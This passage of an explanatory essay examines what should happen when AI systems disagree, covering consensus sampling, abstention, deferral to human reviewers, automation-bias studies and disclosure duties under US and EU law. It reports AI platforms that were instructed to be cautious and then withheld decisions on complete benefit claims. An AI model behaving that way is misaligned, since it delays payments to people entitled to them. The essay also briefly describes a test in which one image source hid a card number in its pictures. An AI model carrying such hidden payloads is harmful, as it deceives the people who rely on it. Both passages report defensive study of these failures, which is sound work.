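The developer doesn't need to know which models are safe or be able to recognise an unsafe answer. But the guarantee is of little use unless at least s models are safe, an assumption that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge is neither trivial nor inherently justified. They point out that some attacks work on many language models at once, which may leave no safe group to rely on.

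Safety alone also doesn't ensure that the method gives an answer. To limit the chance of abstaining, Kalai and colleagues need a majority of the models to be safe and to overlap, meaning that they give similar probabilities to some of the same answers. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 20%, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R, which is 35% for 10 rounds and 12% for 20. But doubling the rounds also doubles the upper limit on risk. Even harmless language models may overlap very little on long texts.

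In a test with 30 prompts, one of three image sources hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would have returned a tampered image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no tampered images, and it abstained on 37% of the prompts when limited to one round but on none when allowed four. However, the tampering source was deliberately easy to catch, and with so few prompts the true rate of tampered images could still be as high as 12%. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that, if every round fails, tosses a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of the rejected answers.

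Kalai and colleagues note that for yes-or-no questions, overlap is the same as agreement. If two programs give firm, opposite verdicts and the hospital assumes only that one of them is safe, the method always abstains. With three programs, two of them assumed safe, it either returns the majority's verdict or abstains. For these questions, the method therefore works like voting and requiring agreement, and it is equally vulnerable to errors the programs share.

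### Who pays for a refusal

Some systems abstain far too rarely. For *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), Afane, Ouyang and colleagues worked with Colorado's labour department to write test claims for unemployment benefits, some of which lacked a fact the law requires. Four leading AI platforms were given the relevant law and official guidance, but on average they got only 15% of the incomplete claims right. They usually ruled the claimant eligible or ineligible when they should have asked for more information.

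Deciding too early can do great damage. Afane and colleagues report that in 2015 Michigan's automated system falsely accused more than 20,000 people of benefit fraud, and that many had their wages or tax refunds seized before the errors were discovered.

More cautious instructions made the AI platforms withhold decisions on clear claims too. Workers who had lost their income would then have to wait while someone investigated a claim that was already complete. Afane and colleagues got better results by making the system list every legal requirement and check each against the facts before deciding. It was right on 89% of all claims, and when it abstained it named the missing fact, so an official could follow up on that fact instead of starting the review again.

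The cost of abstaining in Chow's rule differs between patients. A patient in no pain can wait an hour for a scan more easily than one struggling to breathe. In the pneumothorax example, if an hour's delay raises the cost of abstaining from 4 to 18 for the patient struggling to breathe, the hospital should never abstain for them.

Systems can also refuse to decide more often for one group than another. Suppose an agency's systems refuse to decide 10% of claims from people with steady jobs and 30% from people with irregular work, and each refusal delays the claim by six weeks. The systems could be equally accurate for both groups on the claims they decide, yet people with irregular work would face this delay three times as often. The agency would miss this difference if it reported only the accuracy of its decisions.

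On the income data, Cooper and colleagues' first method abstained more often for men than for women. They argue that abstaining unevenly and passing those cases to another kind of decision-maker is better than giving one group less accurate and more arbitrary verdicts. They rarely saw large differences between groups on other datasets. Their argument is reasonable if the other decision-maker is competent and quick, but someone has to check that this is true for the group whose cases are passed on more often.

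### A thousand splits and 300 reviews

There are often too few human reviewers to decide every case on which the systems disagree. Suppose two programs read 10,000 cases a week and disagree on 1,000 of them, and the hospital's reviewers can handle only 300 a week. If the hospital sent them every disagreement, the backlog would grow by 700 cases a week. After four weeks it would reach 2,800 cases, more than nine weeks' work for the reviewers.

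The hospital therefore needs a rule for deciding the cases nobody reviews, and a way to choose which cases a person reviews. Suppose each program has an error rate of 7%. Both are then wrong on 2% of cases, or 200 a week, and they agree on all of these. From past records, the hospital knows that in 600 of the 1,000 splits one program's verdict is right 90% of the time, for example because the other program often raises false alarms on such images. In the remaining 400, each program is right half the time. If the hospital follows the program more likely to be right in the 600 splits and either program in the other 400, it will get 260 splits wrong.

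The table shows how much 300 reviews would reduce the number of errors, first with a perfect reviewer and then with one who is right 80% of the time on every kind of case.

| Cases reviewed | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 splits where neither program is favoured | 150 fewer | 90 fewer |
| 300 splits at random | 78 fewer | 18 fewer |
| 300 splits where the records favour one program | 30 fewer | 30 more |
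| 300 agreements at random | 7 fewer | 53 more |

Real reviewers do better on easy cases than on hard ones, so the last two figures are probably too pessimistic. Still, review adds errors whenever the reviewer is less reliable than the verdict she replaces. A few cases where the systems agree are worth checking with a better test, such as a later CT scan, to find some of the 200 shared errors. Stanford's monitoring model for brain scans also limits demands on the radiologist's attention by warning her only at certain levels of agreement.

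These figures count all errors equally. A hospital should also prioritize cases where a mistake or a delay would do the most harm.

### Learning to defer

If a system abstains whenever its uncertainty is high, the decision may pass to a person who is even less likely to be right, as the last column of the table shows. Learning to defer addresses this problem. Banerjee and colleagues describe it as an extension of abstention that takes into account the expertise of whoever decides next.

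A developer collects past cases with the system's verdict, the human's verdict and the correct answer, then uses them to train a model to predict when the human will do better on a new case. Suppose the system has a 60% chance of being right about a blurred X-ray and the radiologist has a 55% chance. The system should keep the case despite its low confidence. On another image, the system might have a 90% chance and the radiologist 98%. She should take that case if she has time, even though the system's confidence is fairly high. If the hospital could review only 300 cases a week, it would choose those in which her advantage, weighted by the harm of a mistake, is largest.

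The method needs human verdicts on cases of every kind, including those the system would normally decide itself. If radiologists had read only the difficult images, the developer couldn't tell how well they would read the rest. The method also has to model each person separately, because radiologists differ in how readily they overrule a program, and a model of the average radiologist could send a case to the wrong person. People also change as they work with a system, so last year's verdicts may not show how well they perform now.

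### Do people follow the score they see?

A person can correct an arbitrary verdict only if she doesn't simply adopt it. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether people adopt such verdicts in the 2022 admissions round of a highly selective American university. They built two models of about equal accuracy to predict whether the university would admit an applicant. One learned from a single year of past applications and the other from two. Each model sorted the applicants into deciles, numbered 1 to 10.

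The models placed 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths, and their scores differed by 1.5 tenths on average. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. If the officers had relied heavily on the score, applicants would have done better when the officers saw the higher one.

Among applicants whose scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which could easily be chance. The effect didn't grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened. The choice between two equally good models could have made thousands of decisions arbitrary, but it seems to have made little difference.

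Lee and colleagues say their data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. However, the university admitted only about 4% of the applicants whose scores differed, so a one-point effect would have changed their chances by about a quarter. The experiment therefore does not rule out an effect that would matter to applicants.

The experiment is a weak guide to disagreements between medical AI systems for three reasons. First, the officers saw only one score, so it doesn't show what people do when two scores conflict. Second, they had essays, recommendation letters and other material that the models lacked or used differently, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention. Third, admissions decisions have no correct answer, so nobody can say whether the officers' independence improved their decisions. Lee and colleagues also can't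 tell whether the officers ignored the score or used it but discounted small differences.

Other research shows people relying too much on machines. Lee and colleagues cite work on automation bias, in which people miss a system's errors even when they have the information to catch them. They describe a study by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. The radiologists who rejected fewer of their pulmonary embolism program's positive results over time may have been learning the same habit.

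But people don't always defer. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff at a child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Overrides can also do harm. Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode bail recommendations to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

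Showing the reviewer that the two programs disagree might reduce over-reliance, because she can't follow both. Afane and colleagues argue that people can find and override a system's errors if the system gives clear signs of uncertainty, and two opposite verdicts are such a sign. But she could still follow whichever program she usually trusts. A hospital can guard against this by having her record her own reading before she sees either result.

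### Should disagreement bring in another person?

*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) proposes a "rule of disagreement" for doctors who use AI as a second opinion. A doctor may go ahead if the AI's diagnosis matches hers, but must ask another doctor if it contradicts hers.

Kempt and Nagel base their argument more on responsibility than on accuracy. Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons, and one may persuade the other. A diagnostic program, however accurate, can't take part in such a discussion or take responsibility for a mistake. A doctor can't fully explain following it against her own judgment, or dismissing it. Kempt and Nagel compare this to a colleague who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before explaining it. They argue that the doctor shouldn't just adopt the colleague's conclusion, even if he had an excellent record.

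In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) object to relying on a second doctor to settle a disagreement. They describe a 75-year-old patient with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An imaginary AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. Clots need prompt treatment, so waiting for a second doctor could do harm. She might also suggest a third option, adding to the disagreement, and she has human limits and biases too.

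Pozzi and colleagues think the doctor could instead learn from her disagreement with the system. The system can compare the patient with many similar ones, but the doctor has heard the patient's worries about bleeding and seen that the patient is stable. She might choose a shorter course of blood thinners, which neither had proposed. This works for treatments that can be adjusted by degree, but it helps less with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a lung has collapsed.

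The other half of the rule is also open to doubt because it assumes that agreement should make a doctor more confident. Jongsma and Sand question that assumption in an earlier commentary, and the evidence on shared errors supports them. Kempt and Nagel themselves recognise that a doctor who sees the machine's answer first could fit her own diagnosis to it, so they suggest a system that responds only after she has given hers.

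Kempt and Nagel wrote about a doctor and one AI system. When two systems disagree, any verdict the doctor reaches will contradict one of them, so their rule, taken literally, would require a second doctor for every split. The 1,000 splits a week in the example would then need 2,000 readings by doctors, but the hospital has time for only 300. A better version would call in a second doctor only when the first is still unsure after her own examination and a mistake would be serious.

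### What the reviewer needs

Another person helps most when she has something the systems lacked. The man with chest pain has a 53% chance of a pneumothorax after the programs' disagreement. Suppose a radiologist reads the same X-ray with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and her errors are independent of the programs'. If she sees a pneumothorax, the probability rises to 90%, above the 80% at which the hospital should treat. If she doesn't, it falls to 20%, which is still too high for the hospital to clear him. Her errors are probably not independent, because faint images are hard for both people and programs to read, so her reading would change the probability less.

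A CT scan with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99% would raise the probability to 99% or lower it to 2%. Either result would settle the question at the costs assumed earlier, so ordering the scan may be the most useful thing a reviewer can do. For the unemployment claims, the most useful step may likewise be to phone the employer for the missing fact. METR, too, could assess Anthropic's risk report better because it had its own tests and months of evidence from public use.

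Sometimes no new evidence exists. If a laboratory has used up all the DNA on a plastic bag, a second analyst has to work from the same peaks and choose a threshold too. She can check the first analyst's assumptions for mistakes, which may take days, but she can't measure a faint peak again to find out whether it was real. If she finds no mistake, the laboratory can decline to report a result.

A doctor may not have that option. If the man with chest pain is too ill to wait for a scan, she has to either treat him or clear him. Given the harms assumed earlier for each kind of mistake, she should treat him, because the 53% probability is well above the 17% at which treatment becomes the better choice.

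## Who should be told that the systems disagreed?

If the doctor treats the man with chest pain without ordering a scan, his record may show only that an AI program found a collapsed lung. He would not learn that a second program had found nothing, and neither would a court that later heard a complaint about his treatment or the regulator that oversees both products. The patient, the court, the regulator and the doctor could each use that fact differently.

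### What a report can contain

The shortest report gives only the raw verdicts, for example that program A flagged a pneumothorax and program B did not. Anyone can understand this, but many readers will take it to mean the chances are even. In the earlier examples, a split meant a 1.8% chance of disease for one patient and a 53% chance for another. A non-specialist learns much more if the hospital adds how many past patients with the same split turned out to have the disease.

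A report can also show how much a risk estimate depends on the choice of model. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, define the viable prediction range as the lowest and highest risk that any model in the Rashomon set, the set of near-best models, gives a person. If g(x) is the risk that model g gives person x, then

viable prediction range = [lowest g(x), highest g(x)] over all models g in the Rashomon set

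In one example, two models have almost the same error and make the same yes-or-no predictions, but one puts a certain person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. Comparing only the yes-or-no predictions would miss this difference.

To estimate the range, a developer retrains the model while forcing it to assign the person a particular risk, then checks how much the overall error rises. Suppose the best model has an error of 0.410 and assigns a patient a 20% risk, and the developer accepts an error of up to 0.420.

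| Risk the model must give the patient | Lowest error it can reach |
|---|---|
| 5% or less | 0.424 |
| 10% or less | 0.418 |
| No condition (gives 20%) | 0.410 |
| 30% or more | 0.413 |
| 40% or more | 0.419 |
| 50% or more | 0.432 |

The patient's estimated risk therefore ranges from about 10% to about 40%, depending on the model. If the hospital treats people whose risk is above 30%, the choice of model determines whether she gets treatment, but if the threshold is 50%, she goes untreated whichever model it uses.

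This range may not contain the true risk, because all the near-best models could be wrong in the same direction, but a non-specialist could easily assume that it probably does. One extreme model can also widen the range. If 99 models put a patient's risk at 20% and one puts it at 60%, the range is 40 percentage points wide, although the standard deviation is only 4 points. Banerjee and colleagues use the variance of the estimates as well as their range. A hospital with two purchased programs can't retrain them to calculate the range, so it can report only their two estimates.

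Finally, a report can state that the case lies outside the validated range, for example because nobody has tested either program on patients lying face down. This is probably the most informative statement for a non-specialist, because it explains why neither verdict deserves much weight. But disagreement alone doesn't show that a case is outside the range, so the hospital must first compare the patient with those in the validation studies.

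### The person deciding

A doctor who knows that the systems disagree can look at the image again, order a scan or ask a colleague. Experiments suggest that people often don't use such information well. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, had 428 people judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI model that was right about 15 of them. Some participants also saw a second opinion from another person. These participants followed the model less often, so they accepted fewer of its errors but rejected more of its correct answers. Their accuracy didn't change significantly. In a second experiment, with 516 people, it made little difference whether the researchers attributed the second opinions to a person or to another AI model. Accuracy fell in two of the four groups that saw them.

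But many of these second opinions were poor. One set agreed with the model on only 30% of the reviews, and an adviser who agrees that rarely with a model that is 75% accurate can be right about at most 55% of them. Two validated programs should give better advice. In a third experiment, 336 people worked with the model, and some groups could also request a second opinion. Those who requested one accepted fewer of the model's errors without rejecting more of its correct answers, but only when the second adviser usually agreed with the model. Because they chose to ask, they may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't fully account for.

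Showing people the second system's verdict with its reasons may make them less likely to follow the first system when it is wrong. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, asked 178 people to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones, using 20 reviews on which two models disagreed. One group saw the first model's verdict with the words that supported it highlighted. Another group also saw the second model's opposite verdict and highlighted words. The second group was significantly less likely to follow the first model on the eight reviews it got wrong. Highlighting the first model's evidence for both sides had less effect, which suggests that the second model's dissent mattered and not just the extra information. But accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

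In another experiment, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from a single AI system. Some also saw the verdicts that the system reached from the photographs alone and from the written details alone. When those two verdicts conflicted, seeing them made no difference, and people rejected about 46% of the system's errors either way. When the two verdicts matched, seeing them cut the share of errors that people rejected from 37.5% to 25%. By design, the system was right 75% of the time in both situations, so the agreement was no reason for extra confidence. Unlike a doctor with two rival programs, these participants always had the system's overall verdict to rely on.

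A visible dissenter can help people resist a wrong majority. In Tsuchiya and Baba's *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a prediction, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000, and then saw advice from AI models that were each 70% accurate. With three models, participants who were right at first kept their answer only 21% to 42% of the time, depending on the task, when all three contradicted them, and 60% to 75% of the time when one agreed with them. A dissenter also made participants less willing to accept a correct majority. With five models, the advice improved accuracy when the models split four to one but not significantly when they split three to two. Two programs that disagree are evenly split, so showing a doctor only their verdicts may help very little.

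Mishra and colleagues suggest telling people what a disagreement implies about the system's reliability. For the man with chest pain, the report could show that one program found a pneumothorax and the other did not, and that about half of similar patients with the same split result had one. The doctor could use that figure instead of guessing which program to trust.

Withholding the second score from a decision-maker matters most if she relies heavily on the first. The admissions officers studied by Lee and colleagues didn't seem to, but they cite research by Stevenson and Doleac in which Virginia judges gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores. If an equally good model would have produced a lower score, a judge who sees only the higher one might impose a longer sentence for no good reason. However, Lee and colleagues also cite a randomized trial in which a pretrial risk score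 had little overall effect on judges' decisions.

### The person affected

A patient who learns that the systems disagreed can ask for another test or mention a symptom that nobody recorded, and a loan applicant can challenge a refusal or try another lender. Haghighat and colleagues note that an applicant may have grounds to question a refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) adds that this complaint doesn't depend on the prediction being wrong. A bank could be right that an applicant would default and still have no good reason for choosing the model that refused her over the one that would have approved her.

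The public seems to care more about how an organization resolves such disagreements than about whether they occur. In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) surveyed 358 people in the United States about tasks that included detecting tumours, choosing people for tax audits and upgrading airline seats. Participants rated a model's fairness, learned that a second, equally good model would sometimes disagree with it, and rated the first model again. Their overall ratings didn't change significantly. Participants became slightly less confident that the model would make good and fair decisions, but slightly more likely to call its use appropriate.

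The researchers then offered participants pairs of ways to resolve a disagreement. They chose a human expert in 79.5% of the pairs that included one, and random selection in 27.9%. They also disliked using the original model's verdict, which is what happens when nobody checks for disagreement. In most of the tasks they preferred options that cost nothing extra, but for tumour detection and two other high-stakes tasks, cost made no significant difference to their choices.

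Meyer and colleagues didn't ask how people would feel if the models disagreed about their own case, but they expect this would lower the fairness ratings. The closest evidence is about disagreement between an AI and a doctor. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* by Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), 1,606 American adults imagined they had been screened for lung cancer. When a radiologist alone advised waiting six months for another scan, 37% chose an immediate scan instead. When they also learned that an AI program had rated the risk higher and recommended the immediate scan, 52% chose it. They also rated that radiologist lower, but they didn't lower their ratings of a radiologist who recommended more testing than the AI.

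Some of those extra scans may have been a reasonable choice. The AI had estimated the risk of cancer at 5% to 15%, and the radiologist had estimated it at 1% to 2%. A patient who learns this has a new reason to worry, and Madanay and colleagues did not specify which estimate was correct. People who generally prefer more medical care reacted most strongly against the radiologist who advised waiting, so two patients facing the same disagreement may want different things.

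### A court

A court can respond to a disagreement between the programs only if it knows about it. It can then hold a hearing on whether the programs are reliable for the sample, exclude one or both results, or let the jury hear both and question the experts.

Silence can also make the remaining evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose three programs each wrongly accuse 5% of innocent people and correctly accuse 90% of guilty ones, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them accuses an innocent person is

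1 − 0.95³ = 14%

If three programs each falsely accuse 5% of innocent defendants and their errors are independent, at least one of them will accuse an innocent defendant about 14% of the time. A prosecutor who runs all three and reports only one that accuses the defendant therefore nearly triples the rate of false accusations, while the jury still hears that the rate is 5%. If the programs always made the same errors, the rate would stay at 5%.

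The effect on one defendant can be worse. Suppose one program classifies him as guilty and the other two classify him as innocent. A jury told only about the first program would calculate a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18, in favour of guilt. But this split occurs for 2.7% of guilty people and 13.5% of innocent people, so it is five times more probable if he is innocent. If the other evidence made guilt and innocence equally likely, the jury would put the probability of guilt at 95% after hearing about the first program alone and at 17% after hearing about all three.

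This distortion can occur without anyone hiding a report, if an analyst stops as soon as a program gives a useful answer or chooses a program because its answer suits one side. Choosing a program for its record on known samples is reasonable because that choice doesn't depend on the defendant, but choosing after seeing the results in his case favours whichever program happened to make the convenient error. Choosing the settings after seeing the results creates the same problem. STRmix's results for the plastic bag in California varied enormously with the threshold and the assumed number of people. Defence lawyers can be selective too, and so can an insurer that looks for the program least likely to support a claim.

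American law partly protects defendants against this. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defendant and is material to guilt or punishment. Evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would change the outcome. *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) confirmed that the duty covers favourable evidence known to the police and others acting for the government. In federal cases, a defendant can also request the results of scientific tests that are material to preparing the defence.

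If a state laboratory ran two programs and one cleared the defendant, prosecutors would therefore usually have to disclose that result. But the duty covers only evidence that favours the defendant, so some disagreements fall outside it. Ratios of 1,000 and 1 million both point towards guilt, and a prosecutor might not regard the lower number as material. Prosecutors also decide first what is material, often without knowing what the defence will argue. They don't have to look for a disagreement either. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the Court said that the police have no constitutional duty to perform any particular tests. The defence has no equivalent of the *Brady* duty, and federal rules generally let it withhold the results of a test it doesn't plan to use.

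In the New Jersey case about STRmix, Sellitti and Lerer argued for the defence that no sample has one true likelihood ratio, because different systems, assumptions and users produce different ones. If so, a report should at least name the program, version and settings used to calculate its ratio. They also objected that Bode, the private laboratory, had no "uninformative range", a band of ratios too close to 1 to count as evidence. Such a band would prevent some apparent conflicts. If a laboratory treated everything between 1 in 100 and 100 as uninformative, ratios of 20 and 1 in 20 would both be inconclusive instead of supporting opposite conclusions.

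### A regulator

A regulator can do little with one disagreement, but it can see patterns that no single hospital would notice. Suppose a software update makes program A disagree with other programs on images from one type of scanner, and 20 hospitals each see five extra disagreements a month. Each hospital might attribute its five to chance, while a regulator that collected all 100 could investigate the update. It could then warn users, make the company narrow the program's approved uses or require a correction.

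The rate of disagreement can also give an early estimate of the error rate. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* cites a finding that two models trained separately in the same way disagree about as often as each one is wrong. By the earlier formula, they therefore share about half their errors. With a 10% error rate, they would disagree on 10% of cases and both be wrong on 5%. If disagreement then rose to 15% at one hospital, the error rate might have risen too, and the regulator could act before anyone had confirmed the diagnoses. The relationship is approximate and concerns retrained copies of one model. Rival products may share more or fewer errors, so a regulator would first have to measure how their disagreements relate to their errors.

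### What the rules for AI products require

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and systems used in credit, hiring, public benefits and law enforcement. Article 13 requires the company that supplies such a system to explain its accuracy, its known limits and how to interpret its output. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, recognize their own tendency to rely on them too much, and override them. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 also generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it does not require a second AI system.

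The Act also requires organizations to tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make, or help make, decisions about them (Article 26). Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of the main elements of a decision that significantly affects them and of the system's role in it. An honest explanation might have to mention that two systems gave opposite answers, but the Act doesn't explicitly require this. Article 86 also doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, as most X-ray programs are.

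The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on the rules that define high-risk systems, so it probably has little effect until those rules apply.

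The EU's data protection law already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions. In a 2025 case about a credit score, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice suggested that a company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result. An applicant could then learn how a higher income would have affected the result, but not how using a different model would have.

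US rules require medical-device manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals must report device-related deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. A disagreement between two programs is not in itself a death, an injury or a malfunction. Program B might miss a pneumothorax while still performing at its stated sensitivity, so the miss may not count as a malfunction. The FDA also requires the labels of some radiology software to describe situations in which the program may fail, but not how often it disagrees with other programs.

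None of these product rules expressly requires anyone to report that two systems disagreed. The *Brady* duty comes closest in practice, but it applies only in prosecutions where the undisclosed result favours the defendant.

### Objections to routine disclosure

Telling every patient about every split would alarm many people for little benefit. In the earlier example with correlated errors, only 19 of about 1,090 patients with a split had the disease. A hospital could wait until it had resolved the split before telling the patient, or tell her at once only if she had a choice to make. Either policy would spare many people needless worry but let the hospital decide what each patient needs to know.

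Disclosure could also encourage defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. A doctor who must record dismissing an AI program's flag may prefer to order a scan. If doctors did this every time the systems disagreed in the same example, they would order about 57 scans for each sick patient they found. A written policy could protect a doctor who clears a patient with a 1.8% chance of disease, since she could show that she had followed the hospital's rule. But the policy would not remove the pressure from patients, who reacted badly to the radiologist who recommended less testing than the AI.

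Another worry is that a duty to disclose disagreement could lead to endless challenges. Anyone who loses a decision could train another model in the hope that it would disagree, and in the COMPAS data the choice among nearly equal models could change the prediction for 44% of defendants. Risk estimates vary even more, and Meyer and colleagues cite a finding that they differed by more than 10% for at least 82% of people in each of three datasets. A notice that almost everyone receives would soon lose its meaning. One answer is to limit the duty to systems that an organization actually ran on the case. Meyer and colleagues also suggest publishing the overall share of cases that get conflicting predictions, which would inform the public without notifying each person.

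This limit on the duty strengthens the last objection. If an organization must disclose any disagreement it finds but has no duty to look for one, the easiest way to avoid disclosure is never to run a second system. *Brady* and *Youngblood* together already give prosecutors this incentive. Without a second system, the organization would also lose a chance to catch errors, so the duty to disclose could leave patients and defendants worse off.

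A regulator could weaken the incentive by requiring every organization to run a second system on a random sample of cases and report how often the two systems disagree. It could also require each report to state whether anyone ran a second system on the case. A hospital that had run only program A would then have to say so, and the patient could ask why.
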